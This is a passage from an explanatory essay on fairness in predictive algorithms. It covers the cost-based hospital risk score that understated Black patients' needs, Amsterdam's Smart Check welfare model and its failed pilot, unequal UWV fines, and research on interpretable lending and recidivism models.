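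The extra care comes from "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex health problems a team of nurses, more primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so hospitals want to offer them to the patients who will benefit most. Estimating that benefit directly would require working out how each patient would fare with and without the programme. Hospitals instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and buy software to predict those needs. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. Obermeyer and colleagues did not name the product they studied, but Wang and colleagues identify it as Optum's ImpactPro.

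The algorithm uses a year of a patient's insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medication and costs, but not race. It is trained to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. At the hospital in the study, the software automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme, and prompted doctors to consider it for other patients above the 55th percentile.

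Cost was a reasonable thing to predict, because sicker people usually cost more, insurers record costs precisely, and the programme was partly meant to save money. The rest of the industry also predicted cost. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms, including this one, it measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

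Obermeyer and colleagues had data from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes, and more severe kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Based on earlier research, the difference in diabetes alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

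This happens because hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency visits and dialysis. Poverty accounts for some of this, since even insured patients may lack transport or be unable to leave work. Mistrust and doctors' attitudes probably matter too. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors, and those with Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care. A model that predicts cost well will learn this difference in spending even if race is not among its inputs.

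To see how much this affected selection, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This shows how large the gap was, but a better model would not necessarily reach 46.5%, because the simulation used illnesses that the patients turned out to have, which no model could know in advance.

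### Why the usual checks found nothing

The algorithm was well calibrated for cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The algorithm would also have passed the test that Northpointe's defenders favoured for COMPAS.

Comparing selection rates would have been even more misleading. Black patients were much sicker on average than white patients, with 1.9 active chronic illnesses to 1.2, and the algorithm should have selected far more of them. But because they were about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those automatically selected, an auditor might have concluded that the algorithm favoured them.

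The gap showed up only when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison, because companies keep their algorithms private and hospitals keep medical records confidential. The researchers worked with a hospital that had both the scores and the records, and they knew what the algorithm had been trained to predict. They contacted the manufacturer only after they had finished. They did not need to understand how the model turned a set of claims into a score to make any of their comparisons.

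### Changing the target

They then trained three models of their own on the same kind of data, again without race. The models differed only in their target variable. "Avoidable cost" means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
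|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the prediction target from total cost to chronic illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. Whether this made the model less accurate depends on the outcome used to measure accuracy. The illness model's top group accounted for about a quarter less of total spending than the cost model's, but for 41% more of the chronic illness and nearly as much of the avoidable cost. Avoidable cost is arguably the better of the two financial measures, because these programmes work mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home.

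When Obermeyer and colleagues reported their findings to the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then tried predicting a combination of health and cost instead, and the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

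### Was it only inaccurate?

A sceptic could reply that this case doesn't show that fairness differs from accuracy. The hospital cared about health, the model predicted health inaccurately, and a model that predicted it better was also fairer to Black patients.

Much of this is right. The repair didn't need a separate threshold for each race or any of the trade-offs that arose in the COMPAS case. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that biases of this kind can be fixed by changing what the model predicts rather than the statistical technique. Some complaints about unfairness are complaints about inaccuracy, once someone has identified what the model should predict.

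Identifying the right target is the hard part. Health need is what social scientists call a construct, something they want to measure but cannot observe directly, and construct validity is the extent to which a measurement captures it. A count of chronic illnesses gives an underactive thyroid the same weight as heart failure. A target based on the risk of death would favour older patients, and one based on pain would favour people with arthritis. The sickest patients may also not be the ones a team of nurses can help most. A hospital could defend either avoidable cost or chronic illness as its target, but in the table Black patients get 21% of the places under the first and 27% under the second. More data would not settle which is right, because the disagreement is about whose needs should come first.

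Even recorded illness depends partly on access to care, since people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses. Wang and colleagues cite a study of stroke prediction in which four of the six most important variables measured how much patients used health care, rather than medical signs of a stroke. A model trained on diagnoses probably still underestimates the needs of people who struggle most to get to a clinic.

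Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, turn ideas about validity from social science into questions that a team should discuss before it builds anything, including whether the prediction task is legitimate. Huang and Grote count the choice of target among the things that justify using a model, and hold that developers and the institutions that use a model bear the burden of showing that it is reliable. The hospital case supports placing that burden on them rather than on patients. A patient can appeal when an insurer refuses treatment, but these patients were never offered a place in the programme and so had no refusal to appeal. Even if one of them had obtained the score, it would have looked like a good forecast of next year's bills.

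### Testing or explaining

Some philosophers of medicine think doctors should care more about whether a medical algorithm has been properly tested than about whether its results can be explained. They think it is a mistake to demand an explanation, though that is many people's first instinct.

People who favour accuracy over explanation find good examples in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't fully understand how lithium works. Surgeons badly harmed patients by acting on a convincing explanation. For decades they performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would stop cancer from coming back, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. Doctors' own judgement is also opaque, and the reasons they give may be rationalisations. If a hospital chooses a readable model over a more accurate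 one, some patients will be misdiagnosed as a result.

On this view, the pneumonia model that gave asthmatics a low risk of death made sound predictions, and the danger lay in using them to decide who could wait for care. The remedy is to approve a model only for the specific decision it was tested on, as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and to compare the model with existing practice in trials that measure patients' health.

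Krishnan (2020) argues more generally in *Against Interpretability* that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justification or non-discrimination, and that there may be better ways to achieve those goals. Krishnan also argues that a causal explanation of an output may not justify it. Pedeferri (2021), summarising the paper, reports that Krishnan compares such an explanation to a person describing their neurons firing when asked the reason for an answer.

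The algorithm had already done well in tests against cost. Testing it against patients' health would have caught the problem, provided that somebody also compared Black and white patients. A trial that reported only the average outcome could have shown the programme succeeding while Black patients continued to miss out.

An explanation of the model would probably have done worse. It would have shown that previous spending and serious diagnoses raised a patient's score, as anyone would expect, and that race was not an input. A thoughtful doctor might have wondered about patients who needed care but hadn't received it, but wouldn't have known how many there were. The most useful information was the name of the target variable, which you can find out without interpretability research. Krishnan's argument therefore holds up well here, although the defenders of testing still need someone to choose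 the right outcome to test.

### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues go further and question whether institutions should make decisions this way. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict an individual's future and then making decisions about that individual based on the prediction. They compiled 47 examples from 387 articles, reports and web pages, and studied eight in detail, including COMPAS and the hospital algorithm. They argue that the same seven flaws recur.

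| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | A student is likely to drop out because of a planned move to another city, so support aimed at keeping the student in school would achieve little |
| The target is not what matters | Health costs stand in for health needs |
| The training data do not match the place of use | Some areas use a pretrial risk tool although violent reoffending there is less than a tenth as common as in its training data, and detain too many people as a result |
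| Prediction has limits | The company Epic claimed an AUC of at least 0.76 for its sepsis tool, but outside researchers measured 0.63 |
| Technical fixes cannot remove group disparities | Different base rates rule out having both calibration and equal false positive rates |
| Proper appeals use up the savings from automation | The Netherlands wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, many of whom could not get incorrect data put right |
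| People adapt to the score | A proposed kidney allocation score would have given patients less reason to look after their kidneys, because those whose kidneys failed younger would have had a better chance of a transplant |

Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to show that a system avoids these flaws before anyone uses it. In their 2023 draft, they called such systems "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the published 2024 version, they write, slightly more mildly, that the systems "fail on [their] own terms".

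For the hospital algorithm, Wang and colleagues rate the evidence as only partial or circumstantial on five of the seven flaws. They also argue that redesign cannot easily remove the flaws, which is hard to reconcile with the 84% reduction from a new target. But that improvement came only after the industry had scored patients by cost for years and outsiders with unusual access had prompted the change. This is a good reason to make developers prove their case in advance, even if many of the flaws turn out to be repairable.

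Two of the hospital study's researchers, Mullainathan and Obermeyer, are also prominent defenders of prediction. In a 2015 paper with Kleinberg and Ludwig, they argued that many policy problems resemble deciding whether to take an umbrella. The umbrella has no effect on the rain, so a good forecast is all you need. Their main example was hip and knee replacement, which does little for somebody who will die within months. They calculated that giving the riskiest 10% of operations to healthier patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations but would postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died.

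Wang and colleagues object that this means nearly four wrong postponements for every futile operation avoided, and that the model predicts death when it should predict who will benefit. They say they have never come across a real umbrella problem. Their objection may be too harsh on the surgery example, because the operations would go to other patients who also need them. If a hospital can't operate on everyone, the model should be compared with whatever method the hospital would use otherwise.

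Defenders of prediction think those other methods are usually worse. Johnson and Zhang, whose argument Wang and colleagues report, point out that officials who write eligibility rules often leave their goals vague, use crude categories and never test whether the rules work. Interest groups also lobby to have their own members included. Human decision-makers are inconsistent, biased and hard to retrain.

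The hospital data offer some support for this. Doctors made many of the final decisions about who joined the programme, and the patients who enrolled accounted for 3.3% of all active chronic illness. Patients chosen at random from the same score bands would have accounted for 3.4%, and those whom the new model predicted to be sickest would have accounted for 7.6%. Of the patients chosen by the new model, 29.2% would have been Black, compared with 19.2% of those who enrolled. The doctors may have known things that the records did not contain, such as who would turn up to appointments, and administrative rules excluded some patients. Still, these numbers make it hard to conclude that the hospital should have relied on its doctors alone.

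Wang and colleagues' best alternative is a set of simple public categories, partly based on predictions. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, American authorities gave early priority to health workers and older people. Age strongly predicted death, but the authorities prioritised health workers partly to recognise the risks they had taken for others. People could work out roughly when their turn would come and argue about whether the order was right. A hospital could similarly offer places to everyone with, for example, five or more serious chronic illnesses. This rule would predict somewhat less accurately, but patients would know that the programme existed and whether they qualified.

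### American rules on clinical algorithms

In May 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in federally funded health care. The rule prohibits discrimination through tools that support decisions about patient care. From May 2025 it also required hospitals and insurers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

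A search for tools that use race as an input would have missed the hospital algorithm. The algorithm did use age and sex, so the duty to identify it would probably still have applied, but for reasons unrelated to its flaw. The rule does not specifically require anyone to check whether the target variable is a good measure of need.

The hospital algorithm is a case of disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Enforcing rules against disparate impact is a further difficulty, because in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make it a low priority.

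## Amsterdam's welfare check: a transparent model tuned for fairness

The childcare benefits scandal, one of the failures that Wang and colleagues cite, made many Dutch people distrust fraud detection software. In 2013 the tax authority began using a model to choose which claims to investigate. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) describes how the model treated non-Dutch nationality as a sign of risk and learned to concentrate on poorer households. Parents who had made a small administrative mistake, or none, had to pay money back. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many families fell into debt, and in January 2021 the government resigned.

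Amsterdam had used a "Fraud Scorecard" that took account of welfare applicants' education, neighbourhood, gender and whether they had children. In 2019 the city started work on a replacement, Smart Check, which it wanted to be fairer than the scorecard and better than its own staff.

### How Smart Check scored an application

When somebody in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and sends it to investigators if something looks wrong. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and in some cases visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator, told reporters that this can mean the city has "wrongly harassed people".

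Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker's initial review. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought it could keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection.

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of interpretable model that gives each input its own separate effect on the score. For an application with 15 inputs, *x*₁ to *x*₁₅, the model calculates a sum:

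*s* = *b* + *g*₁(*x*₁) + *g*₂(*x*₂) + … + *g*₁₅(*x*₁₅)

Here *b* is a constant, and each *g* is a curve that gives the number of points for each value of one input. Some models of this type also have terms for pairs of inputs. The training algorithm builds the curves by going through the inputs in turn and making a small correction to one curve at a time. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−*s*), then converts the sum *s* into a score between 0 and 1. Anyone can print the curves and see how much each input contributed to a person's score.

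Amsterdam set the threshold at 0.56, which corresponds to a sum of about 0.24. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an applicant gets 0.30 for having received benefits before, −0.20 for modest savings, 0.25 for having several addresses on file, and nothing from the constant or the other inputs. The sum is 0.35 and the score is 0.59, so the model flags the application. A caseworker could tell the applicant that without the points for addresses, the score would have been 0.52 and the application would have passed.

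The model's inputs included previous benefits, assets and addresses. The designers excluded gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation worthy", a label that the city admitted involved subjective judgement.

### An equal burden of wrongful investigation

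In *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that had already investigated welfare algorithms elsewhere in Europe, explains how the city tested the model for bias. The figures for the city's first model show how much the result depends on which measure of bias is used.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
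| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the last measure and on non-Dutch applicants by the others. The city decided to equalise the measure in the second row, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share, across groups. Officials reasoned that needless investigations hurt people, so every group should bear the same burden of them. They thought the last measure had more to do with efficiency than with the effect on vulnerable groups.

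The choice is practical because officials can calculate the false positive share by checking only the applications that the model flags. To calculate the false positive rate, they would also need to know how many of the others contained errors. But equal shares do not protect honest applicants equally. The figures in the table imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants were not worth investigating. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of each group, it would have met the city's standard, but a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would have had a 35% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

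The first model did not meet the city's standard. Officials ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

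The city also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than foreigners.

### Reweighting the old files

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each old file counted during training. They gave more weight to Western applicants' files that had been worth investigating and less to those that had not. They did the reverse for non-Western applicants.

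The usual way to set such weights is to calculate how many files of each kind there would be if nationality and outcome were unrelated, then divide that by the actual number. Suppose that 510 of 1,000 files were worth investigating, and that 400 of the 1,000 concerned non-Western applicants. You would expect 51% of those 400, or 204, to have been worth investigating. If the actual number was 240, each of those 240 files gets a weight of 204/240, or 0.85.

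| | Files | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 240 | 0.85 | 204 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 160 | 1.23 | 196 |
| Western, worth investigating | 270 | 1.13 | 306 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 330 | 0.89 | 294 |

After weighting, 51% of the files in each group count as worth investigating. The algorithm therefore gains less from using housing histories or other facts that correlate with nationality. Nationality is still not an input to the model, but calculating the weights requires knowing each person's nationality.

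On the 2021–22 applications, this made the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal, as the city wanted. The city's internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Algorithm Register (a public list of government algorithms), the city wrote that Smart Check treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better than staff at identifying applications that needed a closer look.

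### The pilot

In a 2023 pilot, the city ran all incoming welfare applications, nearly 1,600 of them, through the reweighted model, and this time a flag had consequences. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the register entry lists April to July.

The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the city had built it to flag fewer. The applications it flagged were barely more likely to be worth investigating than those caseworkers flagged. The bias had also returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than foreigners.

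Lighthouse Reports gives no margin of error for these figures, but a rough calculation suggests they are very uncertain. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, then it wrongly flagged 80 men and about 98 women. With numbers this small, the 95% confidence interval would range from women being about 8% less likely than men to be wrongly flagged to about 60% more likely. If the model had wrongly flagged 20% of the men, and the rate for women were still 22% higher, the interval would just exclude zero difference. The city also compared several pairs of groups, which made it more likely to find a gap that was due only to chance.

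The outcomes are not independent of the model either. The Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed the same applications as Smart Check, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old process, which made a comparison with caseworkers impossible. The register entry probably explains the difference. An enforcement employee checked each flagged application before a full investigation began, knowing that the model had flagged it. The city trained these employees not to defer to the model, but nobody knows how well the training worked.

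In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the council that the pilot was over.

### Why the correction did not hold

Chance may explain some of the gap between men and women, but it is a poor explanation for the extra flags. Those probably came from the training data, in which more than half of the files had been worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such files starts from a base rate of about one problem in every two applications.

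This effect is larger than it may seem. Suppose that 7% of live applications are worth investigating and that they otherwise resemble the training files. In the training data, a score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27 to 1. Among live applicants, the starting odds are 7 to 93 instead of about 1 to 1, so the same score means odds of about 0.096 to 1, or a chance of roughly 9%. The city would investigate an applicant at the threshold despite a 91% chance that the application was in order. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

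A higher threshold would have reduced the number of wrong flags, but would not necessarily have spread them more evenly between groups. The data scientists had calculated the weights from old investigations and checked the result on applications from 2021 and 2022. If the people who applied in the summer of 2023 had different housing histories or savings, a correction that suited the old files could have been too large for the new ones, which would produce a reversal like the one the city saw. This is only a guess, and Lighthouse Reports found the reversal harder to explain than the extra flags.

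The old labels were another weakness. Sennay Ghebreab, who heads a research lab at the University of Amsterdam that the city consulted, warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn to associate that group with more fraud. But the caseworkers' measured bias was against Dutch applicants, whom they wrongly flagged more often, while the first model was biased against foreigners.

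The two findings are compatible. If caseworkers send Dutch applicants to investigators on weaker grounds, more of those investigations will find nothing. The files will then show a lower rate of errors among Dutch applicants than among foreign applicants, even if both groups make errors equally often. A model trained on the files will score foreign applicants as riskier. So a bias against Dutch applicants in choosing whom to investigate may become a bias in their favour in the model. Reweighting can even out the totals, but it can't add data on people whom nobody investigated.

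Even on the data where reweighting worked, it made other disparities worse. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that gap widened. The city had not noticed because its bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong also grew, as expected from the arithmetic behind the COMPAS dispute. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials that a model could pass a test on nationality and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. Each further division of the applicants leaves fewer people in each group, so with 1,600 applications the city would soon have been unable to tell bias from noise.

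None of these problems would have been visible in the model's curves. A curve may show that a third address adds 0.1 to the sum, which sounds reasonable enough. It doesn't show who tends to have three addresses, whether an investigator five years ago was right to mark a file as suspicious, or how common errors are among this year's applicants. The city found the bias by counting wrong flags in each group, which it could have done equally well with a model nobody understood. The choice of an interpretable model did make it easier to explain a score to an applicant, and nothing in the pilot suggests that it caused the failure. (Whether such models predict less well is a separate question, which research on lending has examined more thoroughly.)

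The city's openness was more useful than the model's transparency. The city gave reporters several versions of Smart Check. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so it ran Lighthouse Reports' tests on those records itself and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says this arrangement was the first of its kind, as far as its reporters know. Outsiders had to trust the city, which could not reproduce all of its own earlier results, but the arrangement let them learn about the effect on parents.

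### A successful test or a bad idea?

The city can argue that the pilot ended as a test should. It tried the model in stages, measured bias by a standard it had chosen in advance, and stopped when the results were bad. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, contrasts this with the attitude that a project must work and will continue no matter what. Smart Check ran for a few months, whereas the tax authority's model ran for years. By the city's rough estimate, Smart Check cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

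The city was also accountable in Bovens's sense, with the council as the forum. Groot Wassink later told the council that it would have been very hard to justify a pilot that had shown "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised it. But the council became involved late. Its members had heard about Smart Check only in the month the city planned to start the pilot, after years of work. The algorithm's entry in the public register is also misleading. Last edited in September 2025, it marks the algorithm as out of use but still lists its superiority to staff as an advantage and leaves out what the pilot found.

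One weakness in the argument that the test was a success is that the city could probably have discovered the excess of flags before any flagged applicant had to deal with an investigator. It had already shown that it could run a model on real applications and re-check the flags without consequences for anyone, and it could have done this again with applications from early 2023.

De Koning and some colleagues wanted to keep testing for about another year. Loek Berkers, one of the data scientists, thinks the city avoided a harder question by ending the project, because it went back to caseworkers whose bias it had measured but not corrected. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

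The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, first saw the plan for Smart Check in autumn 2021. Its criticism persuaded the designers to use fewer inputs and to drop age. In March 2022 the council still asked the city to abandon the experiment, arguing that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and was "disproportionate" when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

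This objection holds even without bias. When fraud is this rare, most of the people any method flags will be innocent unless the method is extremely good. If 3% of applicants are fraudulent and caseworkers investigate 7%, at least four in seven of those investigated are innocent, even if the caseworkers catch every fraud. The same arithmetic counts against the caseworkers, but the council objected to the existing system too. Anke van der Vliet, a longstanding member, told reporters that the council had always complained about discrimination in it. She and other advocates would have preferred the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the endless paperwork and officials' distrust of claimants.

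De Koning may be right that the council was too emotional about the benefits system to ever agree, but the council predicted the pilot's outcome better than the city did.

Amnesty International wants governments to ban risk profiling outright in social security, policing and migration, whether or not a human makes the final decision. It uses the term to mean estimating how likely people are to break a rule, usually from their resemblance to people who broke it before. It argues that removing nationality from the inputs achieves little, because almost everything else an agency records, including housing and spending, also reflects inequality. It considers statistical fairness corrections inadequate and human review too late, because the agency has already treated the person as a suspect. It also argues that a correlation does not justify treating members of disadvantaged groups differently,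 even if the model predicts well.

Amsterdam's experience supports much of this, especially the doubts about technical corrections. It fits less well with Amnesty International's claim that profiling *inevitably* targets historically marginalised groups. After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often, though also women and parents. A defender of Smart Check could say that this bias was adjustable and that another year might have removed it. Even if it had, the objection to treating people as suspects because of whom they resemble would remain. A city that accepts that objection can still investigate an applicant whose declared rent contradicts the land registry, because the discrepancy is evidence about that applicant.

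In October 2023, a few weeks before it stopped the pilot, the city's executive rejected giving up algorithms altogether. In a letter to the city's audit office, it mentioned cars that scan number plates to check whether drivers have paid for parking (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). This is a fair argument against banning all algorithms, but it has little bearing on Smart Check, because the city can look up whether someone has paid for parking. Bodaar has since ruled out using AI to assess welfare applicants again.

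### Unequal fines at the UWV

A ban on profiling software would leave officials to choose whom to investigate. Recent reports about the UWV, the national agency that pays unemployment and disability benefits, suggest that this can go badly. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes an internal analysis of 1,682 files from the agency's fraud unit. In the region that includes Amsterdam, people with non-Dutch surnames made up 44% of the files and received 74% of the fines, or about 3.6 times as many fines per file as people with Dutch surnames. In the southern district, they made up 36% of the files and received 71% of the fines.

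Software does not appear to have played a part. EenVandaag's *Racisme en discriminatie bij afdeling handhaving UWV* (2026) reports that an investigator, while discussing a claimant, said the solution was to kick all Moroccans out of the country. It also cites a former personnel officer who heard from departing staff that people with foreign names got extra screening. A 2015 work instruction listed the applicant's country of origin among the characteristics that staff could use to select cases, which is a form of profiling, though in a written instruction rather than software. The UWV says that nobody ever used this criterion and that it was removed in 2020. Mariëtte Patijn, an opposition MP, contrasted the case with the childcare scandal, saying that the UWV's own people were at fault, not systems that selected wrongly by accident.

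The surname figures do not prove discrimination, because they do not show whether the two groups had committed equally serious violations. Dagblad010's *Vijlbrief* (2026) reports that the UWV considers the data and method unsuitable for drawing conclusions. But the agency's board had the analysis from December 2025 and did not commission the specific follow-up study it recommended. A broader external investigation is due by the end of 2026. Amsterdam learned more about Smart Check in a few months than the UWV seems to have learned about its own staff in years, mainly because the city had decided in advance what to measure.

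An agency can count the same things when people choose whom to check. Gemeente Amsterdam's 2024 draft letter to the council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, sets out a plan to add random checks to the checks staff make when something looks suspicious. Random checks bother some people who have given no cause for suspicion, but they also show how common errors are in each group, unaffected by anyone's choice of whom to check. Neither Smart Check's training files nor the UWV's list of fines can show this.

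## Lending models: what interpretability and fairness cost in accuracy

Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine so that anyone could see how each input affected a person's score. Many developers assume that making a model this transparent must reduce its accuracy, and many assume the same about making it fairer. These are separate claims, and research on lending offers evidence on both. Lenders have large datasets of past loans and a clear outcome to predict, and they lose money when they predict it badly, so they have good reason to notice even a small drop in accuracy.

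### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Rudin defines a black box as a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. The usual remedy is a post-hoc explanation, typically a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin wants courts, hospitals and lenders to use an interpretable model from the start instead.

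A post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to the black box. If it were, the lender could use the explanation itself as an interpretable model and would not need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about one applicant in ten, and applicants cannot tell whether theirs is wrong.

Even an explanation that matches every output of a model may rely on different inputs than the model does. Age and criminal record correlate with race in American data, so if a model uses only those two inputs, an imitation of it might still attribute a high score to the defendant being Black. Rudin thinks ProPublica made roughly this mistake when it fitted its own statistical model, with race as an input, to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. The criticism doesn't affect ProPublica's counts of wrong flags, which required no model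 of COMPAS.

Rudin also points to practical problems. COMPAS ignores how serious the current charge is, and a judge who doesn't know this cannot adjust for it. Typing errors are also a problem, because if clerks get 1% of answers wrong on a form with more than 130 questions, over half of all forms will contain a mistake. Fewer scores would be affected if, as equivant maintains, most of the answers are not used to calculate them. With ten relevant answers, mistakes would affect about one score in ten, but a defendant can't tell which mistakes matter without seeing the formula.

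Rudin suggests two possible laws. The stricter would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder would allow black boxes but require companies to report how accurate interpretable methods were at the same task. Rudin concedes that a company cannot easily charge for each use of a formula that fits on a card, and suggests paying developers a lump sum instead.

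How much either law would change depends on how often the interpretable model really does perform equally well.

### The FICO challenge

In 2018 the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), which produces the main American consumer credit score, ran a public competition using data on people who had applied to borrow against their homes. Entrants had to predict who would repay and explain their predictions. According to *AI Explainability 360* (2021), FICO tested the explanations by showing them to data scientists, who had to guess what the model had predicted without seeing the predictions. Correct guesses counted for 70% of the mark and speed for 30%.

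Rudin was on a team that submitted a model with no black box, described in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018). The model sorts 23 facts about an applicant into ten groups, such as past delinquency, estimates the risk of default from each group, and combines the ten estimates into one. The following table shows the points, rounded to two decimal places, for one of the 23 facts, an outside rating where higher is better.

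| Outside rating | Points towards default |
|---|---|
| 63 or below | +1.80 |
| 64–70 | +1.02 |
| 71–75 | +0.27 |
| 76–80 | −0.33 |
| 81 or above | −1.09 |

The points come from a series of steps. One step adds 0.78 for anyone rated 63 or below, the next adds 0.75 for anyone rated 70 or below, and so on. The training procedure does not allow negative steps, so a better rating can never make an applicant look riskier. FICO had asked for this property, and many black-box models lack it.

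Across five random splits of the data, the model was as accurate as the neural networks and other methods that Chen and colleagues tried. It won a prize in the competition. *AI Explainability 360* reports a much shorter model, with two rules of three conditions each, that was 72% accurate, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind.

The ten-group model supports Rudin's conclusion that interpretable and black-box models performed equally well on these data. The two-rule model, however, would make about 20 more mistakes per 1,000 applicants than the best model, a difference that a large bank would probably notice. Even the best model was wrong about one applicant in four, which suggests that the data contained few complicated patterns for a black-box model to detect.

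Chen and colleagues were not sure FICO would want to publish such a model. They wrote that they may have served FICO's customers better than FICO itself, which might prefer to keep a "secret sauce".

### Three rules that match COMPAS

Rudin also helped to develop CORELS, an algorithm that looks for the best short list of if-then rules. It minimises

(share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

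where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.005, a further rule has to correct at least 0.5% of the training cases. For the Broward County data, CORELS produced a list that predicts an arrest within two years if any of these is true:

- the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20
- the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
- the defendant has more than three prior offences

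*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compares rule lists with COMPAS on ten test sets. The lists averaged 66.5% accuracy and COMPAS 66.0%, a difference much smaller than the variation between test sets. Dressel and Farid found that untrained volunteers who read short descriptions of defendants could match COMPAS, and *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* largely replicated this. Its volunteers were right 64% of the time, COMPAS 65% and a logistic regression 68%. Volunteers who weren't told after each case whether they were right had an accuracy of 62%.

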